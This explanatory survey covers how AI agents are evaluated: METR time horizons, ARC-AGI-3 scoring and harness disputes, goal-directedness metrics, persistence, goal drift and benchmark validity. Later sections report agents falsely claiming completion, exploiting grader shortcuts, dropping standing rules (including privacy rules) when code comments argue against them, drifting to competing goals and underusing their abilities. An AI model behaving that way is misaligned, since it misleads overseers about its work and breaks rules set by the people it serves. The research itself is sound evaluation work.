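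Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims a far larger error. He argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Barry's alternatives mostly lengthen the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's method allows for the variation in difficulty that Moss describes, and for the strongest models it gives nearly the same success curves as the simpler method, so an error of that size seems unlikely for those models.

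METR does not publish horizons for higher success rates. In the table's example, the 99% horizon would be 1.2 minutes for the first agent, 12 minutes for the second and 1.7 minutes with constant risk, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

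### How much can the trend bear?

Kwa accepts much of the criticism and defends a narrower claim. He says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last. But he stands by the long-run rate of growth. Horizons have ranged from seconds to many hours, so even a twofold error in one model's horizon hardly changes that rate.

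*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% threshold is arbitrary because people fail some of these tasks too. It instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. That measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. The idea is reasonable, but the human failure rate in METR's data is a weak basis for it because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

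Other critics think that the chart makes AI look too capable. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share it as a sign that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading, and Kwa gives two reasons why its tasks might make models look more capable than they are. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. And any task that a program can grade is also suitable for training, so developers may be training their models on very similar tasks.

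Researchers agree less about where the trend is going. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the results for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. Moss argues that the data aren't enough to distinguish these paths. The difference greatly affects forecasts. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumed acceleration moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

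The original paper projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it around September 2027. But METR's earlier set had no task longer than 30 hours, and it may be hard to say what a one-month horizon would mean. People usually do a month's work with colleagues and a manager who answers questions, while all of METR's tasks were self-contained when Kwa wrote about them. He asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none, and answers that without tasks that involve working with a person, "there is no right answer".

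## Can it work out an unstated goal in an unfamiliar setting?

Nearly all the tests described so far, including METR's tasks, come with instructions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has none, so the agent must work out both the goal and how to achieve it.

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the agent can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move, though most games allow only some of these actions. Nothing changes until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for official tests, given in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply, but not what counts as winning.

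ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one public game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to try the controls and watch what happens (exploration), work out how the guards and patrols behave (modelling), guess what would end the level (goal-setting), and find a route (planning). Each public game has six to ten levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

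The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless by leaving out letters, numbers, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Only 25 games are public. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 hidden games, and another 55 are for a competition.

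### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. An action is any turn in which the agent submits a command or move that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model don't count, so a model can think for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

For each completed level, let h be the human baseline number of actions and a the agent's number. The level score is

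S = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%, and not the 10% that a plain ratio would give. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both put the maximum at 115%.)

The 100-action case could not occur in an official test. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level (50 in this example), and the level scores zero. A level completed within the limit scores at least (1/5)², or 4%. ARC Prize calls the limit's effect on scores negligible, which is true for the level itself, but a stopped agent also never reaches the later levels, where it might have done better.

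The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number. If an agent finishes the first four levels of a five-level game, it has completed levels that carry two-thirds of the total weight (10 out of 15).

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
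| 4 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 1.44 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 5.34/15, or 35.6%, although the agent finished 80% of the levels. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, or 66.7%. Otherwise, an agent that earned 115% on the first four levels would get 76.7% without finishing the game. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

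RHAE is based on success weighted by path length, a measure from robot navigation. It compares a model's performance with that of people who were also seeing the game for the first time, rather than with the shortest possible route, so it allows for the actions anyone would need to learn the rules.

### The human baseline and why it changed

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games, and about ten people tried each game. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They got no instructions and had one attempt at each game. A game qualified only if at least two people completed every level.

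At first, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's number of actions, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why both rules changed in April 2026. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and a wrong guess could put the minimum number of actions out of reach, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. The cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%.

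The baseline is now the median number of actions among players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of players is even. Suppose four people finish in 8, 12, 20 and 40 actions. The old baseline would be 12 and the new one 20. An AI that takes 24 actions would score 25% under the old baseline and 69% under the new one. The change raised actual scores by only about half a percentage point at the time.

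Since the cap is now 115%, a very good score on one level can make up for a weaker score on another. ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as matching the median player on every level, but the new rule doesn't require that.

### Objections to the scale

Critics objected at launch to the comparison between humans at "100%" and AI below 1%. The human figure means that at least two people solved each game, not that the average person scored 100%. In the data ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of the 342 games they started, or 42%. In one game, two of 14 players succeeded. OpenAI later estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* makes the same complaint about the previous benchmark in the series, which listed humans at 100% when the average was nearer 53%.

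The new baseline only partly addresses this objection, because the median leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level. But the 42% probably understates what people can do. Players earned $5 for each game they solved and had limited time, so it made sense to abandon a hard game and try another. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes. ARC Prize excluded the players who most obviously rushed. Its main claim is now that ordinary people can solve every game, which the data support.

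The other complaint was that squaring makes slow success look like failure. The designers reply that with a plain ratio, an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which would blur the difference between near-human play and much worse play. They also wanted to penalize brute force. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition mainly searched for a winning combination by trying as many actions as possible.

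That is a good reason to measure efficiency, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. Suppose each game has six levels, and a model completes only the first level of every game, using three times the baseline number of actions. It has completed a sixth of all levels, but its score is 1/21 × 1/9, or about 0.5%, the same score as the best model at launch under the revised rule. Publishing the share of levels completed beside the RHAE score would remove the ambiguity.

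### From below 1% to 99.9%

Every frontier model that ARC Prize tested on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25% and Grok-4.20 at zero, all under the original rule. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% about two weeks later.

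In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because of the caps, that margin adds almost nothing to its RHAE score.

Once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they solved. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its planned moves. In separate tests with a harness that let it run code, it built small programs for each game. For tu93, it began with a maze solver, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what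 happened on the grid.

Fewer actions did not mean a lower cost. The test with the highest reasoning setting and the Adapter cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Action efficiency measures how much experience of a game a player needs, not how much computation goes into each move. It matters most where mistakes do serious harm or trials are slow.

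### One model, two scores

Both harnesses give the model the same games. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter summarizes the earlier part, which is called *compaction*.

This second harness followed a dispute in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving the model with only its recent moves and brief notes about them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output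 tokens. Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in official tests. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger gap.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted part of the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out harnesses built for this benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but found this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

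Good evidence supports drawing the line there. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score on the hidden games was 7.8%. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against its observations. They also used another model to rerun games that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Scores like these depend on how much people have worked out about the games in advance.

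Astra's results at different reasoning settings give some idea of why the general settings matter so much.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The well-known figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings, but the gap at the same setting is about as large. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, perhaps because without it Astra did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. With the Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, so retaining private thoughts can't fully explain the gap. Better handling of the game's history probably helped too.

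Both figures depend on the harness as well as the model. The Standard result shows how well the model plays when its own notes are its only lasting memory. ARC Prize uses this harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. These conditions can still suit some models better than others if developers have trained them to rely on different kinds of memory. The Adapter result is closer to what a customer gets from the developer's own products. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move.

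The choice of harness still affects which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that ARC Prize released on December 4.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness. It was presumably the Adapter, because Fable's Standard score is known. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the Adapter, and Fable scores highest with the Standard harness. The Adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to separate the three models, while the Standard scores are more than 30 points apart.

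Much smaller systems have also improved. In the 2026 ARC Prize competition, where entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, the winning team scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics processor. The agent tested its guesses in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. These systems were built for the benchmark, so their scores are not comparable with the official results for general models.

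### What a full score shows

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization, but not as proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. The real world is more complex and open-ended. The agent isn't told the goal of a game, but it knows that some winning state exists and sees a new level when it reaches one. An employee interpreting a vague request may get no such signal.

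A near-perfect score shows that a model can explore, find the goal, learn the rules and plan well enough to win games like these. But you can't tell from a low score which of the four went wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because of a memory problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes diagnosing failures by writing out a correct strategy for each public game and having coding agents compare the models' recorded reasoning with it.

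Keeping the games hidden also can't rule out that a model was trained on the general format. The designers believe that developers' training data, deliberately or not, included enough tasks like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks to make them weaker tests of new situations. In one test, Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it. A developer could generate large numbers of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. The designers call this overfitting to the domain and try to discount it in official scores, but they can't inspect everything used to train a commercial model.

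ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

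## Does the model use the abilities it has?

A success rate doesn't show whether a model lacked an ability or failed to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return).

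The return is the task's own score, such as the height of a tower, averaged over many attempts. GD is 1 if the model does as well as its abilities allow, 0 if it does only as well as random actions, and negative if it does worse than random. A value above 1 means the evaluators underestimated the model's abilities.

For example, a model might have to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 9.5, 8.5, 6.5 and 5.5 cm high. The tallest is 18 cm, and a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the model builds the 18 cm tower half the time and a 16 cm tower the other half, it averages 17 cm, and its GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67.

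This assumes that the model can find the best tower every time. If it could only reach 17.6 cm on average, the same 17 cm would give a GD of 2/2.6, or 0.77. A weaker model can therefore have a higher GD than a stronger one that builds the same towers.

### Estimating what a model could have done

Nobody can observe the return with full use of abilities, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from subtasks. In their version of the tower task, the model doesn't know the heights. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine readings cuts that to about 3%. The estimate has four steps:

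1. In a separate test, the model only has to find the height of one block, and the evaluators record its error.
2. A simulation takes the true heights from an attempt at the full task and adds a randomly chosen recorded error to each.
3. It picks the two blocks that now look tallest and records the true height of the tower they would make.
4. After 10,000 repetitions, the average height is the estimate.

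The other three tasks use the same approach. In one, the model is given the heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. The subtasks test how many divisions it can list (there are 15 for five blocks), how accurately it adds up heights, and whether it picks the best division. Another task also requires the model to build the towers, while the environment randomly changes some of its actions and inserts irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything and hides the heights again.

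### What eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using 30 random seeds per task and three, four or five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

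The usual failure was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any.

A model's goal-directedness (GD) often differed from its task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers, so their GD was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the combined task, but about as many as their subtask scores predicted, so their GD was high.

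The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a lasting property of a model, but the four tasks share a setting and several subtasks. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing this would take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only a little. It built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed far below what its abilities allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five older models. Calling a task pointless reliably made their answers shorter and worse, while promises of $1,000 and other incentives had mixed effects.

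Nahum and colleagues also asked the models how motivated they were. Their answers correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with an LLM judge's ratings of their work. This is weak evidence that motivation affects performance. The models reported high motivation for tasks such as explaining code and low motivation for ones such as counting to a billion, so both their answers and the judge's ratings may just reflect which tasks a model can do.

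Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models, so the results are weak evidence of how fully the models of late 2026 use their abilities.

### Do subtask scores show what was available?

GD depends on the assumption that subtask scores show the abilities a model could have used in the whole task. Everitt and colleagues discuss several ways this assumption could fail.

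The model may not see how the parts combine, and would then get a low GD because it lacks the ability to plan. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before stacking them. But in the three tasks with two towers, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best. Without the hint, some of the shortfall would have come from misunderstanding the task.

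Models may also do worse in long conversations. To check, the researchers had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation and then build the tower. The models generally did better this way than on the original task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash a partial exception, so length was not the main cause.

These conversations were short compared with real work. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested agents in simulated businesses while increasing the workload about sixteenfold. In one business, the share of individual goals that a Gemini model completed fell from 98.6% to 4.6%. Scores on short subtasks could greatly overstate what a model can do in work on that scale.

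GD can also be too high, because if a model holds back on the subtasks as well, its abilities are underestimated. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible. But they also use the number of measurements in the height subtask as a separate sign of goal-directedness, and models with a higher GD tended to take more. If effort varies on that subtask, some models' errors there don't reflect their full ability. A GD of 1 may therefore mean only that a model tried as hard on the whole task as on the parts.

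Finally, the model may be following habits from its training, such as keeping answers short and finishing promptly, which conflict with measuring a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare the model to people, who also weigh a task against saving energy. GD still measures how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model pursues goals weakly in general.

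*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that trained preferences can override an instruction. The researchers gave coding agents a standing rule, such as passing on user records without anonymizing them, and 12 requests in a row. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule about user records without these comments, but almost always broke it with them. When the researchers reversed both, so that the rule protected privacy and the comments argued against it, the model almost always obeyed the rule.

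Following the rule meant setting one option to "true" or "false", so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. But models do not always drift towards caution. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes stopped following a privacy rule when the comments contained arguments for more useful data.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Other measures don't estimate ability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. Its measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's actions, one assuming that the system pursues a particular utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and the other that it acts at random.

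For a single decision, the first prediction gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β is how consistently the system pursues it. Among all patterns of behaviour with the same average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing beyond the goal. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)],

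where P_β is the predicted probability of the action taken and n is the number of possible actions.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives a predicted probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 80% for going towards the cheese. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

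MEG mixes ability with goal-directedness, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell would score low however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, who worked on both measures, designed GD partly to avoid this problem. MEG can also search over many possible utility functions when the goal is unknown, but someone must choose which outcomes those functions may depend on. If the outcome is the system's own output, every system that always responds in the same way looks perfectly goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative.

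Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't need a specific goal. They generate policies in three ways:

- choosing actions at random
- choosing a random reward function, which may reward many situations, and finding a near-optimal policy for it
- doing the same with a *sparse* reward function, which rewards only a few situations

Sparse rewards should favour policies that look many steps ahead. A policy's score is its likelihood under a more goal-directed method of producing policies, divided by its likelihood under a less goal-directed one. In practice, a classifier estimates the probability q that the policy came from the more goal-directed method. If both methods produced the same number of policies, the score is q/(1 − q), so a q of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

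In small artificial environments with ten states, goal-directed policies rarely kept returning to the same state, and this was the most useful clue for identifying them. Xu and Rivera then trained versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with feedback on either every token or one random token per text. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell which feedback a model had received, even for models trained on another set of problems. But feedback on one random token is only a loose analogy for a distant goal, so the test doesn't show that these models planned further ahead.

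### Does it keep going?

Persistence is easier to test, because the evaluator only needs a condition for when the work is finished. Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, and recorded whether they tried again. Apart from the Gemini models, the most persistent models also had the highest GD. But repetition can be misleading, since weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement.

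*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to find a set number of items, such as 100 parts of a software project that match a description. A program checks each item and counts only distinct, valid ones. *Premature stopping* means giving up or stopping to ask the user before reaching the target, and *false completion* means claiming to have finished when the count is too low. The items are fairly easy to find, so a failure is more likely to come from poor persistence than from lack of skill.

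In a simple harness, GPT-5.4 reached the target on 11 of 36 tasks. It succeeded on 17 when the harness prevented it from stopping early, and on 25 when the harness also tracked which items it had submitted and which pages it had searched. Tracking added more successes than preventing early stops did, so the agent was also losing track of its work, which is arguably a problem of memory.

Commercial coding agents had trouble with large targets too. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks with 50 items, but only three of nine in each test with 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help.

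*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival curves, a method from medical statistics, to show how likely an agent is to have kept a commitment up to each turn. Unlike a final count, these curves can distinguish agents that fail early from those that fail late.

### Does it keep the same goal?

An agent may also keep working but gradually shift to a different goal, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed them to pursue a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received emails and news articles promoting a competing goal, such as profit, but were never told to switch.

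The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent puts into stocks suited to its original goal in a run without pressure, minus the same share in a run with pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. In some runs, the agent first had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to cutting emissions. A second score measures inaction by counting how many of the unsuitable stocks the agent failed to sell.

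All four models, from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it only briefly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Scores were much lower when the instructions told the agent to ignore emissions completely. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The agents usually drifted more through inaction than through action.

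Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the conversation with a repeated token caused little drift, so distance from the original instructions was not enough to explain it. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused more drift, which suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

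Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their drift score at each step is

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget.

An agent with 60% of its budget in suitable stocks and 40% in unsuitable ones scores 0.4. Unlike the original score, this one can return to zero if the agent corrects itself.

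Under the original pressure, the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps. But several adopted the wrong goal when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in all the trading tests. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Unclear instructions caused some of the apparent drift. Several models invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks. GPT-5-mini stopped keeping them when it was told explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, so it had misunderstood the goal rather than abandoned it.

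### Looking inside the model

All these measures require the evaluator to know or assume something about the goal.

| Measure | What the evaluator must know about the goal | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GD | The goal and a numerical score for reaching it | Separate tests of every relevant ability |
| MEG | A utility function, or a set of outcomes it might depend on | A way to run other policies in the environment |
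| Near-optimality for sparse rewards | No particular goal, only a way to generate possible ones | Many example policies to train a classifier |
| Persistence | When the work is finished | A program that checks progress |
| Goal drift | The original goal and a competing one | Actions that clearly serve one or the other |

This becomes harder when goals are vague, as Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). Arghal, Chen and colleagues cite this argument in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), and add that an agent can fail while sensibly pursuing its goal if it has a mistaken picture of its surroundings. To test for this, they combined behavioural tests with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

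In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ranging from open spaces to mazes. It saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

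The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run when a locked door blocked the way. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is another case of training competing with the stated goal.

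From the model's activity just before it began to reason, the probes correctly identified what was in about 70% of squares. They usually found the goal and the model's position but also marked neighbouring squares, so the decoded map was blurry. The map's accuracy fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards, while probes for the model's next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5% (random guessing would give 25%). Longer plans were hard to decode. The best probe got the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

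The probes also offer a new way to interpret mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model's inaccurate picture of the grid explains a substantial share of the failures. GD would require a separate test of how well the model reads grids, and that test might not show how the model represented the grid when it made a particular mistake.

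There are reasons to treat the 58% with caution. The model has only four possible moves, and often more than one is good, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did (82.5% compared with about 87%), which is the opposite of what one would expect if the model were acting on the decoded map. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

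A probe can also pick up information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model used what the probes found, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes read the map had no effect, so the experiment doesn't establish that the decoded map guides the model's moves.

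## Does a passing score mean that the goal was achieved?

Almost every figure so far depends on a grader marking attempts correctly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) split that assumption into two conditions: task validity (an agent can solve a task only if it has the intended ability) and outcome validity (the grader marks a success exactly when the agent has solved the task). They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including τ-bench, SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven lacked task validity and seven lacked outcome validity.

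τ-bench lacked task validity. Some of its airline customers ask for something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct end state is then an unchanged database. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that sends only empty replies passes all of them without looking up a ticket or knowing a single rule, and its 38% beat the 35% of an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also list this as a failure of outcome validity, because the grader gives credit for a trivial end state, so the two conditions overlap in practice.

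KernelBench lacked outcome validity. It asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors and compares each program's output with a correct program's output on random inputs. The inputs varied only in their values, not in shape or memory layout, so programs that would fail on other inputs passed. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores. Thirteen of the 46 browser tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because real websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues put the loss for one open model at 28 points on that part of the benchmark. That equals the share of broken tasks, so it looks like an upper limit, since the model would lose that much only if it could otherwise have solved all 13.

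Designers can catch many of these faults before release by running a do-nothing agent and a reference solution on every task. *OSWorld 2.0* also had several frontier agents attempt each task, then checked the trajectories for solutions the designer had not foreseen and for credit earned without meeting the request. It dropped tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous.

### Available shortcuts and shortcuts taken

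In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched existing benchmarks for ways to earn a score without the intended ability. They inspected all 36 tasks of AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems. For each task, they compared the instructions, the information the agent could access, the agent's actions and submission, and how the grader awarded the score.

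Twenty-four tasks (67%) had a shortcut that could earn a score. Eleven had a weakness in the grading procedure, and in eight the agent could reach information that should have stayed hidden. Four had publicly known answers, and one had been generated in a predictable way.

Several agents solved such tasks properly anyway. One agent, which had to write a fast program for matching records between two data sets, wrote a genuine one even though it could have accessed the expected results. The study's main table still counts all 24 tasks as positive findings, although for other benchmarks in the table a positive finding means that a shortcut affected the score. AutoLab's 67% is therefore the share of tasks that had a weakness, whether or not an agent exploited it. Shao and colleagues argue that the weaknesses still need fixing, because a benchmark shouldn't rely on agents not using them.

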